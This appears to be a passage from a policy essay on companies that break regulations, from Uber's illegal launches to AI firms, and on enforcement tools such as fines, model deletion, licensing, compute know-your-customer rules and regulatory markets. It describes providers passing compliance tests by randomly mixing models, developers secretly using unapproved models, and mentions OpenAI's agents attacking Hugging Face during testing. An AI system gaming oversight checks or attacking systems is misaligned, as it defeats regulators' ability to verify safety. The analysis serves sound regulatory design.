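Real democracies rarely meet the third condition, because officials listen more to donors and well-known executives than to ordinary voters. Hughes therefore adjusts the condition so that people excluded from the process may be justified in disobeying an unjust law, but a company that can get a hearing must use the process, even if it is flawed.

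### Uber in Philadelphia

Hughes treats Uber, which operated illegally in Philadelphia between 2014 and 2016, as a hard case. The city required background checks, vehicle standards, fixed fares and a medallion for each cab. Uber easily meets the first condition. On the second, Hughes argues that reasonable people could defend the rules as a way to protect passengers, limit traffic and pollution, or support drivers' pay. Cities introduced medallions during the Great Depression, when fares had fallen so low that drivers skipped maintenance to avoid losing money. He concedes that medallions no longer protect drivers' income as intended, because investors now typically own them and lease them out.

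The third condition is harder to judge. The Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulated taxis, had a reputation for patronage. A Republican governor had appointed most of its board, although the city was overwhelmingly Democratic, and medallion owners seem to have had a strong influence on the authority. Hughes finds this troubling but points out that Uber could appeal to the state legislature. By 2014 Uber was spending heavily on lobbying and had hired former advisers to Barack Obama and David Cameron. The legislature changed the law in 2016, which Hughes takes as evidence that it would have listened earlier. Pennsylvania's utility commission had also granted Uber a two-year provisional licence that excluded Philadelphia, according to Temple Law School.

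The 2016 law could equally support Uber's side. Legislators may have listened because two years of illegal rides had created a group of voters who wanted the service. Hughes replies that Uber already had political access, and that defiance can backfire, as it did with the Dutch transport ministry. Neither point shows that the legislature would have acted without the illegal rides, but Hughes requires only that a company could get a fair hearing, not that it would win.

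He thinks Uber may have been justified in launching, because it could argue in good faith that the taxi rules did not cover it. But once a court ruled in 2015 that they did, he thinks Uber should have suspended UberX and petitioned the legislature.

### Kang: lawbreaking as a way to start a public debate

Kang, a law professor, draws a more favorable conclusion from many of the same events. Before ride-hailing arrived, few voters knew or cared how their city limited taxis. If Uber had asked first, regulators might have refused before the public had tried the service. By launching without asking, Uber let people judge the service for themselves and forced officials to decide in public whether the old rules still made sense. Kang thinks the companies' need for popular support led them to draw voters into decisions that lobbyists and officials would otherwise have settled privately, though he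 does not claim that they acted from public spirit.

His best example is Miami-Dade County, Florida. Passengers there had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Those rules are hard to explain except as protection for taxis. Uber operated anyway with more than 10,000 drivers and paid the drivers' fines. In January 2016, Uber emailed its customers about a bill that it said would force it out. The sponsor withdrew the bill within days, and a bill favorable to Uber won an early vote by 10 to 2. The county later removed many of the rules for taxis as well.

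Kang also includes companies that lost. Scooter firms used Uber's tactics in Santa Monica, California, but many residents resented scooters blocking the pavements, and officials could restrict them without much backlash. New Yorkers' experience of Airbnb helped turn opinion against it. Kang takes these defeats as evidence that launching early gives the public a say but doesn't guarantee the company the result it wants.

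What happened in Austin, Texas, counts against this view. In 2016 Uber and Lyft lost a public vote on the city's rules by 56% to 44% and left. Kang presents the vote as the public refusing to support the companies, and mentions only in a footnote that the state legislature then overrode the city and gave them the rules they wanted. The override was not undemocratic, since state legislators are elected too. But a company that can appeal to a higher level of government after losing a local vote has a second chance that few of its opponents can afford.

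Leaving Austin was at least lawful, and it satisfied Hughes's duty to obey. *Teen Safety, Uber’s Protests, and the Democratic Process* is more critical of Uber's threats to withdraw, arguing that a company respects democracy by complying with rules after losing the argument over them.

### "Spontaneous private deregulation" and the Mercatus reply

In *Spontaneous Deregulation*, Edelman and Geradin (2016) use the term "spontaneous private deregulation" for platforms' practice of ignoring laws that appear to forbid their business. They were advising established companies on how to respond, and Edelman also advised competitors of major platforms. Even so, they accept that some rules should be removed. In 1865 Britain limited motor vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. A few drivers broke the law, and Parliament loosened it considerably in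 1896.

*A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'*, a reply from the free-market research centre Mercatus, proposes the term "regulatory bricolage" instead, from the French word for improvised repair. It argues that platforms have done best where old rules kept newcomers out, as in New York when a taxi medallion cost more than $1 million. On this view, the companies are making repairs that regulators should have made long ago.

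That pattern is plausible, and Edelman and Geradin agree that Uber owed much of its success to cities that restricted taxi licences. But the pattern shows only where disruptive companies appear, not which rules they should break. A shortage of taxis attracts a new competitor whether or not the city's insurance rules are sensible. The reply is consistent with this limit, because it praises companies for breaking rules that "only served the incumbents' interest".

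The three arguments rest on different assumptions, some of which their authors leave unstated:

| Argument | Openness | Reversibility of harm | The public's chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | Not essential, because secret violations are unfair too | Not essential, because breaking the rule is unfair even if no lasting harm follows | The company could have sought a change in the law first |
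| Kang | The public and officials can see what the company is doing | The harm stays limited while people make up their minds | Officials can still say no, and enforce it |
| Mercatus Center | Customers can judge quality, for example through ratings | Little harm to reverse, because the rules protected only incumbents | Customers respond by using the service or avoiding it |

### A licence cap and a safety rule

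Kang's and Mercatus's arguments work best against a cap on taxi licences. Riders notice shorter waits and lower fares within weeks, so a trial gives voters useful information. The losses are mostly financial, though a later vote may not reverse them. The price of a New York taxi licence, or medallion, fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016, and owners would have lost heavily even if the city had then banned Uber.

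A trial reveals much less about a safety rule. Edelman and Geradin give the example of a safer room or driver that reduces a risk from one in 10 million to one in 20 million. No customer could detect that difference from experience. Customers also don't bear all the risk. If an Airbnb flat lacks fire equipment, its guests get a lower price, but the neighbours share the danger and have no say. Competition Policy International's *Whither Uber* (2016) compares skipping insurance, inspections and background checks with a factory that cuts its prices by dumping waste in a river. A popular service may therefore still be harmful, since passengers' ratings don't measure the danger to pedestrians.

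Not every safety rule is worth keeping. But drivers who ignored Britain's red flag rule, which was meant to protect people on horseback, took a risk with other people's safety before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

Hughes uses a different test. He would protect even a licence cap if it has reasonable defenders, but not two French rules from 2014. One stopped hired cars from showing customers their location before a booking, and the other made drivers without another reservation return to base between rides. Hughes sees no purpose in either except to protect taxis. His test may protect too many rules, because a taxi company's lawyer can find a respectable defence of almost any cap. But a company that stands to profit from breaking a rule is a poor judge of whether the rule is indefensible.

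Caps and safety rules often come together. Philadelphia required each taxi to have a certificate, pass an inspection and display a medallion, according to The Regulatory Review's *Philadelphia Cracks Down on Uber* (2016). A company that broke only the cap and met or exceeded the other requirements would have a much stronger case under Kang's argument. Kang cites research that Uber accepted some safety rules while fighting limits on entry and prices. That description of Uber's conduct is incomplete, because the Austin vote was about a safety rule, fingerprint checks on drivers.

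### Open defiance and concealment

Kang's case for public review is much weaker if the company hides from officials. In 2015 the Philadelphia Parking Authority complained that Uber was blocking phone numbers and internet addresses that inspectors had used undercover (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Feds have contacted PPA for inquiry into Uber's Greyball software*). Uber said it used such technology to prevent fraud, test features and protect drivers. In its 2016 settlement with the authority, Uber agreed to restore blocked accounts that inspectors had used (WHYY's *Feds investigate Uber over use of tool to evade Philly authorities*).

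Riders in Philadelphia could still try UberX, so the public did get some of the experience that Kang values. But voters also need to know what inspectors would have found, such as whether the cars were safe and insured. Kang mentions Greyball in a footnote without considering how it affects his argument. He defends companies that break rules to prompt an official decision, so a company like Binance, which hid its American customers to prevent one, could not use his defence at all.

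Concealment matters less to Hughes, who would condemn the lawbreaking whether or not it was hidden. But hidden lawbreaking can't be compared to civil disobedience, which he notes is an attempt to persuade others to change the law.

### Extending the arguments to AI

Hughes and the Mercatus reply do not discuss AI, and Kang only remarks in passing that Tesla's self-driving features may violate certain laws. Nelson (2025), in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, treats ride-hailing as a warning about AI. The essay argues that AI companies, like Uber, are ignoring or weakening existing law to try to decide for themselves how they will be governed. Its evidence is stronger for Uber than for AI, where it relies mainly on lawsuits that the companies could still win. An opinion piece in The Hill makes a complaint close to Hughes's, accusing OpenAI of joining Uber in a "club" of companies that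 skirt the law while others live by the rules.

The case for lighter AI regulation concerns which rules governments should write, and it does not defend breaking them. R Street's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) recommends a "more permissionless approach", in which companies mostly do not need advance approval but some safeguards apply. International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends that officials apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and wait for evidence before adding rules whose costs may be irreversible. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson also favors relying on general law, arguing that "Fraud is still fraud." None of these proposals supports a company that expects existing laws to go unenforced, and such a company undermines the claim that those laws are enough.

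Applying Hughes and Kang to AI in more detail goes beyond what either wrote. Kang limits his argument to rules that governments enforce, because private claimants have no reason to care whether a company is popular. Many AI copyright disputes are private lawsuits, including class actions against OpenAI and Microsoft that *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes as still under way. His argument therefore gives little support to a developer that copied books without a licence. He also assumes that the law is genuinely unclear. Solow-Niederman (2026) argues that AI companies can exploit long-standing tensions between privacy and copyright law when they collect data. If so, some of the uncertainty is real, but companies also have a reason to prolong it.

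Anthropic bought some books and downloaded others from pirate libraries, and Hughes's treatment of Philadelphia suggests judging the two differently. A developer that trained on books it had bought, before any court had ruled, would resemble Uber at its launch, when Uber had an arguable reading of the law. Downloading pirated books is harder to excuse, because rivals paid for their copies and because copyright law has many reasonable defenders.

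Kang's argument applies poorly to companion chatbots, even though they launched openly and millions of people tried them. Passengers and pedestrians could see Uber's cars, but a child's conversations with a chatbot are private, so parents may not learn what it has been saying until the child has been harmed.

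## Which enforcement tools fit AI products

Rules on AI products can fail because the penalty is too small, it comes too late, the company cannot pay it, or nobody outside the company knows what happened. Most enforcement tools address only one or two of these problems. For example, parents who cannot see their child's conversations with a chatbot are unlikely to report a violation, and a larger fine would not change that.

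### Fines and orders to give up the gain

Scaling a fine to a company's revenue or gain keeps it from becoming trivial as the company grows. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation for every developer it covers, whereas the EU AI Act's cap is 3% of turnover. A fine based on the gain fits the deterrence condition better, because a company with a 30% chance of paying must face a fine of more than 3.3 times what it gained. In the UberPop case, Dutch prosecutors took about seven and a half times the profit in fines and confiscated money.

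The main objection to fines is that young companies often have little revenue and no profit. Character.AI never earned more than $5.3 million in a month, and even if it earned that every month, a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be about $1.9 million. Large companies can pay but often delay, as Ireland's uncollected privacy fines show. A government can reduce the benefit of delay by requiring a company to pay the fine or provide a bank guarantee while it appeals. The European Commission already does this with antitrust fines.

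Disgorgement takes away a violator's gain, but an AI company's main gain may be a trained model rather than money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore ordered some companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had ninety days to delete every model it had developed even partly with illegally collected data. The company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner's statement that the FTC had previously let violators keep such technology.

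The FTC has ordered deletion in more cases than the two mentioned in connection with Character.AI's sale. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists seven from 2019 to 2024, including Weight Watchers, the doorbell company Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. But deletion has rarely been litigated, so its legal basis is uncertain. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that one of the FTC's main powers does not let it make companies hand over past monetary gains, a remedy called disgorgement. In the article Jotwell reviews, Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion may survive that ruling because it is not really disgorgement.

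Critics also doubt that deletion always fits the harm. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* proposes considering how well the remedy responds to the harm and how it affects the whole supply chain. If a thousand businesses depend on a general-purpose model, deleting it over one batch of misused photographs would disrupt all of them. An order to retrain the model without the photographs by a fixed date might be fairer.

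The burden of deleting a model also depends on the company's size. LexBlog argues that a large company can absorb the loss of a model or two and rebuild within days or weeks, while a small one may not recover. That is plausible for a modest image classifier but much less so for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Certified Safe (2024)*, a proposal for government approval of frontier models, says they cost over $100 million to train by 2024. Deleting one would be a severe penalty even for a rich developer, and a judge might hesitate to order it.

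### Stopping a product early

An interim order stops or restricts a product before a court or agency decides the case, so the company cannot keep growing in the meantime. The best evidence that this can work is California's suspension of Cruise's permits, which came within weeks of the crash and needed no court order. Court orders are less dependable, as New York's short-lived order against DraftKings and FanDuel showed.

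Officials may be wrong to issue an interim order, and a small company may not survive even a few months off the market. A short time limit and an early hearing reduce that risk. When a competitor or other private party asks for the order, a court can also require that party to put up money to cover the company's losses if the order proves unjustified.

Officials can suspend a permit only if the company has one. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what risks they knew of, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check that a worker has the right to work. If the government suspended a model's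 registration, these buyers would have to stop using it. The scheme would also reach foreign developers that want business customers in the country.

The United States has never tried this with AI. It is unclear whether software would have to check a model's registration every time it called the model, and whether the duty should cover a business that downloads a model for internal use.

Licensing goes further by requiring evidence of safety in advance. *Certified Safe* adapts the process American regulators use to certify aircraft designs:

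1. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, predicts its capabilities and agrees to safety and security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
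4. If the model passes, the regulator allows its release on stated conditions, which include safety measures after release.

Starting enforcement before training matters because a model can do harm before its release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

The best evidence for prior approval comes from medicines and aircraft. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required proof of safety before sale. In aviation, *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. That count ends before the fatal collision near Washington in January 2025, and it leaves out two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators had certified.

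The main difficulty with AI is that nobody has a complete list of tests that would prove a frontier model safe. A developer might also secretly use an unapproved model internally. *Certified Safe* treats both problems as unsolved. Approval therefore seems easier to justify for a narrow product, such as software that prescribes acne cream, than for a general-purpose model, even though the general-purpose model could do far more damage.

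### Reaching people who can pay

Making executives personally liable is most useful when the company can easily afford any fine or has no money left to pay one. Binance's founder was imprisoned only briefly and kept most of his fortune. British financial regulation holds individual managers responsible without relying on prison alone.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with extending such rules to AI agents, which choose their own way of reaching a goal. Regulators usually hold people responsible for risks they could foresee and control, but a bank manager may be unable to foresee or control the risks of an agent that another company built. Microsoft helped fund the research, but the point is sound. It applies less to decisions an executive clearly controls, such as launching without a permit or giving officials a false report.

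Private lawsuits help when officials are slow, as the Illinois case against Facebook showed. But damages can far exceed the harm, which is why Illinois later limited repeat awards. A right to sue also does little for a person who never learns that an algorithm rejected her, or who cannot tell which company in a supply chain caused the fault. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the business that uses an AI system primarily responsible and adding duties for the companies that built and adapted it, in proportion to what each knew and controlled.

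Compulsory insurance and bonds provide money for victims when a company cannot pay them itself. A bond is money that a company deposits, or that a bank or insurer guarantees, before the company starts operating. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. That guarantees victims some compensation, but it is about a fiftieth of what a Miami jury awarded over a single Tesla crash.

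A bond large enough to deter deliberate violations could keep most start-ups out of the market. In the earlier example, it would have to exceed $400 million, or $50 million if a court reliably stopped the company within six months. Insurance for a new AI product is hard to price because insurers have few past claims to work from.

Liability can also extend to those who funded or bought the company. A law could make the buyer in a deal like Google's with Character.AI liable for harm that came before the deal, up to the amount the buyer paid. There is little evidence that this would work, because Google settled before any court decided whether it was liable. After Napster's bankruptcy, music companies sued two of its backers, the venture firm Hummer Winblad and the media group Bertelsmann, and Bertelsmann paid to settle.

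Investor liability could wipe out a venture fund's profit. In the earlier example, that would take an extra liability of about $5.6 million for each of the fund's 18 expected failures. But limited liability lets people fund a risky business without supervising it, and removing that protection for all investors would hurt lawful start-ups too. A narrower rule could apply only to investors who knowingly helped a company break the law, or limit liability to the money investors had taken out of the company.

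### Intermediaries and insiders

New York cut illegal short lets by making platforms refuse unregistered bookings. App stores and payment companies could similarly block AI products that lack a permit or insurance, without anyone having to sue. This is among the best-supported tools, but New York's platforms had a simple list to check, whereas an app store cannot easily tell whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager. It may also remove lawful apps as a precaution or favour its owner's competing chatbot. Users can reach many chatbots through a website instead.

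Cloud providers could help enforce rules on larger models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests copying a rule from banking. Cloud providers would verify the identity of customers who buy more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Providers already measure usage for billing. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip once it has been exported.

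A developer could evade a threshold of, say, 10^26 operations by buying a quarter of that from each of four providers, so the providers or the government would have to compare records. Developers with their own data centres could escape the scheme unless it covered them too. Egan and Heim designed the scheme to oversee the training of new models, and it would do little about a small model that somebody runs on a few privately owned machines.

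Employees often know about a violation long before officials do. A former employee's complaint helped bring federal inspectors to Theranos's laboratory. If protecting whistleblowers doubled the chance of a penalty from 30% to 60%, the fine needed in the worked example would halve to $200 million. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for AI workers, partly because outsiders cannot see whether a developer is using an unapproved model internally. SB 53's own protections mainly cover employees whose job involves managing serious safety risks, though an engineer on another team may notice the problem. Companies reasonably fear mistaken accusations and the loss of trade secrets. A confidential channel to a regulator reduces both risks, but only if the regulator reads the complaints and acts on them.

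### Regulatory markets

Government agencies struggle to write detailed technical rules for AI, and companies that set their own standards do not answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme could cover. The scheme has five parts:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
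2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the private regulator's licence.

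Regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because they must all achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw engineers and investors into building better tests.

The main example is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A government might want high confidence that a frontier model would not help terrorists make a biological weapon. A panel of experts would decide which testing companies could provide that confidence, at first by general judgement and then by specific measurements as the science improved. Developers would have to hire one of those companies. A testing company could hold licences from several countries, so one set of tests could satisfy several governments.

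An agency benefits because it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The danger is that the regulators' income comes from the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark cite two warnings from other industries: credit rating agencies approved bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis without formal government oversight, and American aviation officials lacked the money to properly supervise Boeing's certification work on the 737 MAX. There may also be too few frontier developers to support several competing regulators.

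New York's law on hiring software already created something like the private half of this system, because employers pay independent auditors. Some employers declined to publish their audit results, and the city rarely found out. Licensing the auditors would give officials more control over audit quality, but somebody would still have to find the employers who never ordered an audit.

### Paying private regulators to stay alert

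*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to examine how a government should pay private regulators. In its model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see that decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. Poor testing never catches an unsafe company. Good testing costs the regulator 1 unit more and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time.

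The government can pay in two ways. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, and companies that behave safely only when testing is good, a regulator ends up with the following:

| Payment | Good testing | Poor testing |
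|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty pays a regulator for catching unsafe companies. If good testing leads companies to behave safely, the regulator catches nobody and cannot recover its costs, so it stops investing in testing and the companies become unsafe again. A vigilant incentive pays the regulator for keeping companies safe. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that imitated their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect, while vigilant incentives led many regulators, though not all, to invest in good testing.

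The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that companies can see how good the testing is before they act, that the government can force every company to use a regulator, and that the government discovers the unsafe companies that regulators miss. With the figures in the table, the vigilant incentive fails if the government finds fewer than about 83% of those missed companies. A government that could find that many would have much less need for private regulators, unless it found them only after an accident.

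Bova and colleagues also warn against paying regulators too much, because they might then slow down companies whose products carry little risk. In their example for large language models, which assumed a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping safety work, a regulatory market mostly caused overregulation. The result changed when they assumed large harms to people outside the industry. Their model is therefore better evidence about how to pay regulators than about whether AI needs a regulatory market.

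### An auction for safer models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding companies for exceeding a minimum safety standard, since they have no reason to exceed it if the rule sets only a minimum. Under this scheme, each company spends money to make its model safer and submits the model to a regulator. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. Both companies in a pair may release their models, but the one with the safer model also wins a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their money back.

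The best amount for a company to spend is

b = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where p is the cost of meeting the minimum standard, v is the value of the reward to the company, and F(v) is the share of rivals who value it less. Suppose rivals' valuations are spread evenly between zero and $4 million. A company that values the reward at $2 million should spend an extra $500,000 on safety, and one that values it at $4 million should spend an extra $2 million.

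Compared with a minimum standard alone, the auction raised simulated companies' participation by up to about 15% and their spending on compliance by up to about 20%. These results do not show that an auction would make real products 20% safer.

The model formally assumes that the regulator and the company test the AI system on the same kind of data, and that more safety always costs more. Bornstein and colleagues supported the second assumption with an experiment on software that classifies faces by gender. As they raised the share of minority faces in the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal errors between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Collecting more varied pictures costs money, so the result fits the assumption for that task. The scheme also needs a single score for safety, and a company that aims for a high score may neglect dangers the score leaves out.

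### Rules that providers can beat by mixing models

A regulator may see only a product's outputs while the provider switches between models at random. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a provider can pass a test without improving any of its models.

Suppose a rule caps the error rate at 10% for men and 10% for women. One model makes errors for 5% of men and 15% of women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each user to one of the two models at random, the error rate is 10% for both groups and the product passes.

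Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider while admitting every compliant one only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convex means that any mixture of failing results also fails, and closed means, roughly, that the set includes its boundary. Checklists often break this condition, because a product fails if it fails any single test, and when several sets of failing results are combined this way, some mixtures of them usually pass. In one experiment, a provider mixed three prohibited patterns of results equally. It got a licence from a regulator that checked for each pattern separately, but not from one that also prohibited all mixtures.

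The regulator can close the gap in two ways, and each has a drawback. It can prohibit every mixture of failing results, but it will then reject some honest providers whose results happen to look like a mixture. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average. In the example above, providers cannot get around a 10% limit on the average error for men and women by mixing, but that limit would admit the first model on its own, although the model fails 15% of women.

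The proof assumes that providers act rationally and that the regulator has no access to the models. An inspector with access inside the company might find the switching software, just as investigators eventually learned about Uber's Greyball.

All three models also assume that a company needs the regulator's permission to do business. They help a government design a rule that companies seeking permission cannot exploit, but they do not cover a company that launches without it. Governments still need interim orders and duties on intermediaries to deal with such a company.

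### Matching tools to products

| Product | Why an ordinary fine fails | Most useful tools | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small consumer app with few assets | The company cannot pay | Insurance or a bond before launch, duties on app stores, interim orders, liability for acquirers | Apps that people reach through a website |
| Large developer for which capped fines are trivial | The fine costs less than a short delay | Fines scaled to revenue, court orders that change how it works, whistleblower protection | Long appeals |
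| Open-weight model released from abroad | Officials cannot reach the developer or recall the copies | Registration checks by business users, duties on cloud providers and websites that host the model | Copies on private machines |
| Product whose harm cannot be undone | The penalty comes after the harm | Staged approval from before training, independent testing, whistleblower protection | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |

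For a small app, timing matters more than the size of the penalty. A bond or insurance policy protects victims only if the company has it before the first user arrives, and an app store is well placed to check that it does. A large developer can afford insurance and damages, so an order to delay or redesign a model is a bigger threat to it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. Businesses might stop using an unregistered model, but as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, governments would still struggle to control bad actors who have a copy. If such a model could cause irreversible harm, officials would need to act before its release, and they can do that only in countries where they have authority or can get help.

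### Innovation, incumbents and agency capacity

Advance approval will sometimes delay a useful product or, as Woebot's closure suggests, help to end it. That is a reason to require it only for products that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and to rely on registration and later penalties for the rest. It is also a reason to enforce the rules against companies that skip approval, because otherwise only the companies that apply are delayed.

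Regulation can favour established companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. Licences can also keep newcomers out, as taxi medallions did. SB 53 exempts developers below a revenue threshold from most of its duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a small company can build a dangerous product. A better exemption would depend on what the product can do and how many people use it, and small applicants would pay lower fees. Weak enforcement can favour rich companies too. Uber, for example, could afford appeals that a smaller rival could not.

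Agencies with few technical staff could not use all of these tools at once. Registration would take relatively little work, and agencies would learn about the technology from it. Companies could pay for testing through fees, and buyers, app stores and cloud providers could carry out routine checks. There are also few frontier developers to watch. But agencies that delegate work would still need skilled officials, because a private regulator could exploit weak inspections, like New York City's under its hiring law, as easily as an employer could.

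### Sandboxes and temporary waivers

Companies need a lawful way to test promising products that existing rules forbid. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under official supervision, usually with limits on users or time. A temporary waiver suspends particular rules during the test, like the one Utah granted for Nolla's acne prescriptions. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for violations of the Act but remains liable for harm to other people.

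Sandboxes give the public some of the experience that Kang values in early launches, without requiring anyone to break the law. They work best when the agency decides quickly, because a small company like Josephine cannot wait years for a decision. Publishing the results would let legislators and competitors learn from each trial. Offering rivals the same terms would prevent a waiver from becoming a private monopoly. A sandbox is a poor fit for an open-weight release, because the developer cannot withdraw the model when the trial ends.

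If AI companies can launch without permission and get a waiver afterward, much as Uber got its agreement with California's regulator, they will still benefit from launching first. San Francisco set a better precedent by giving scooter permits to companies that had waited for permission.
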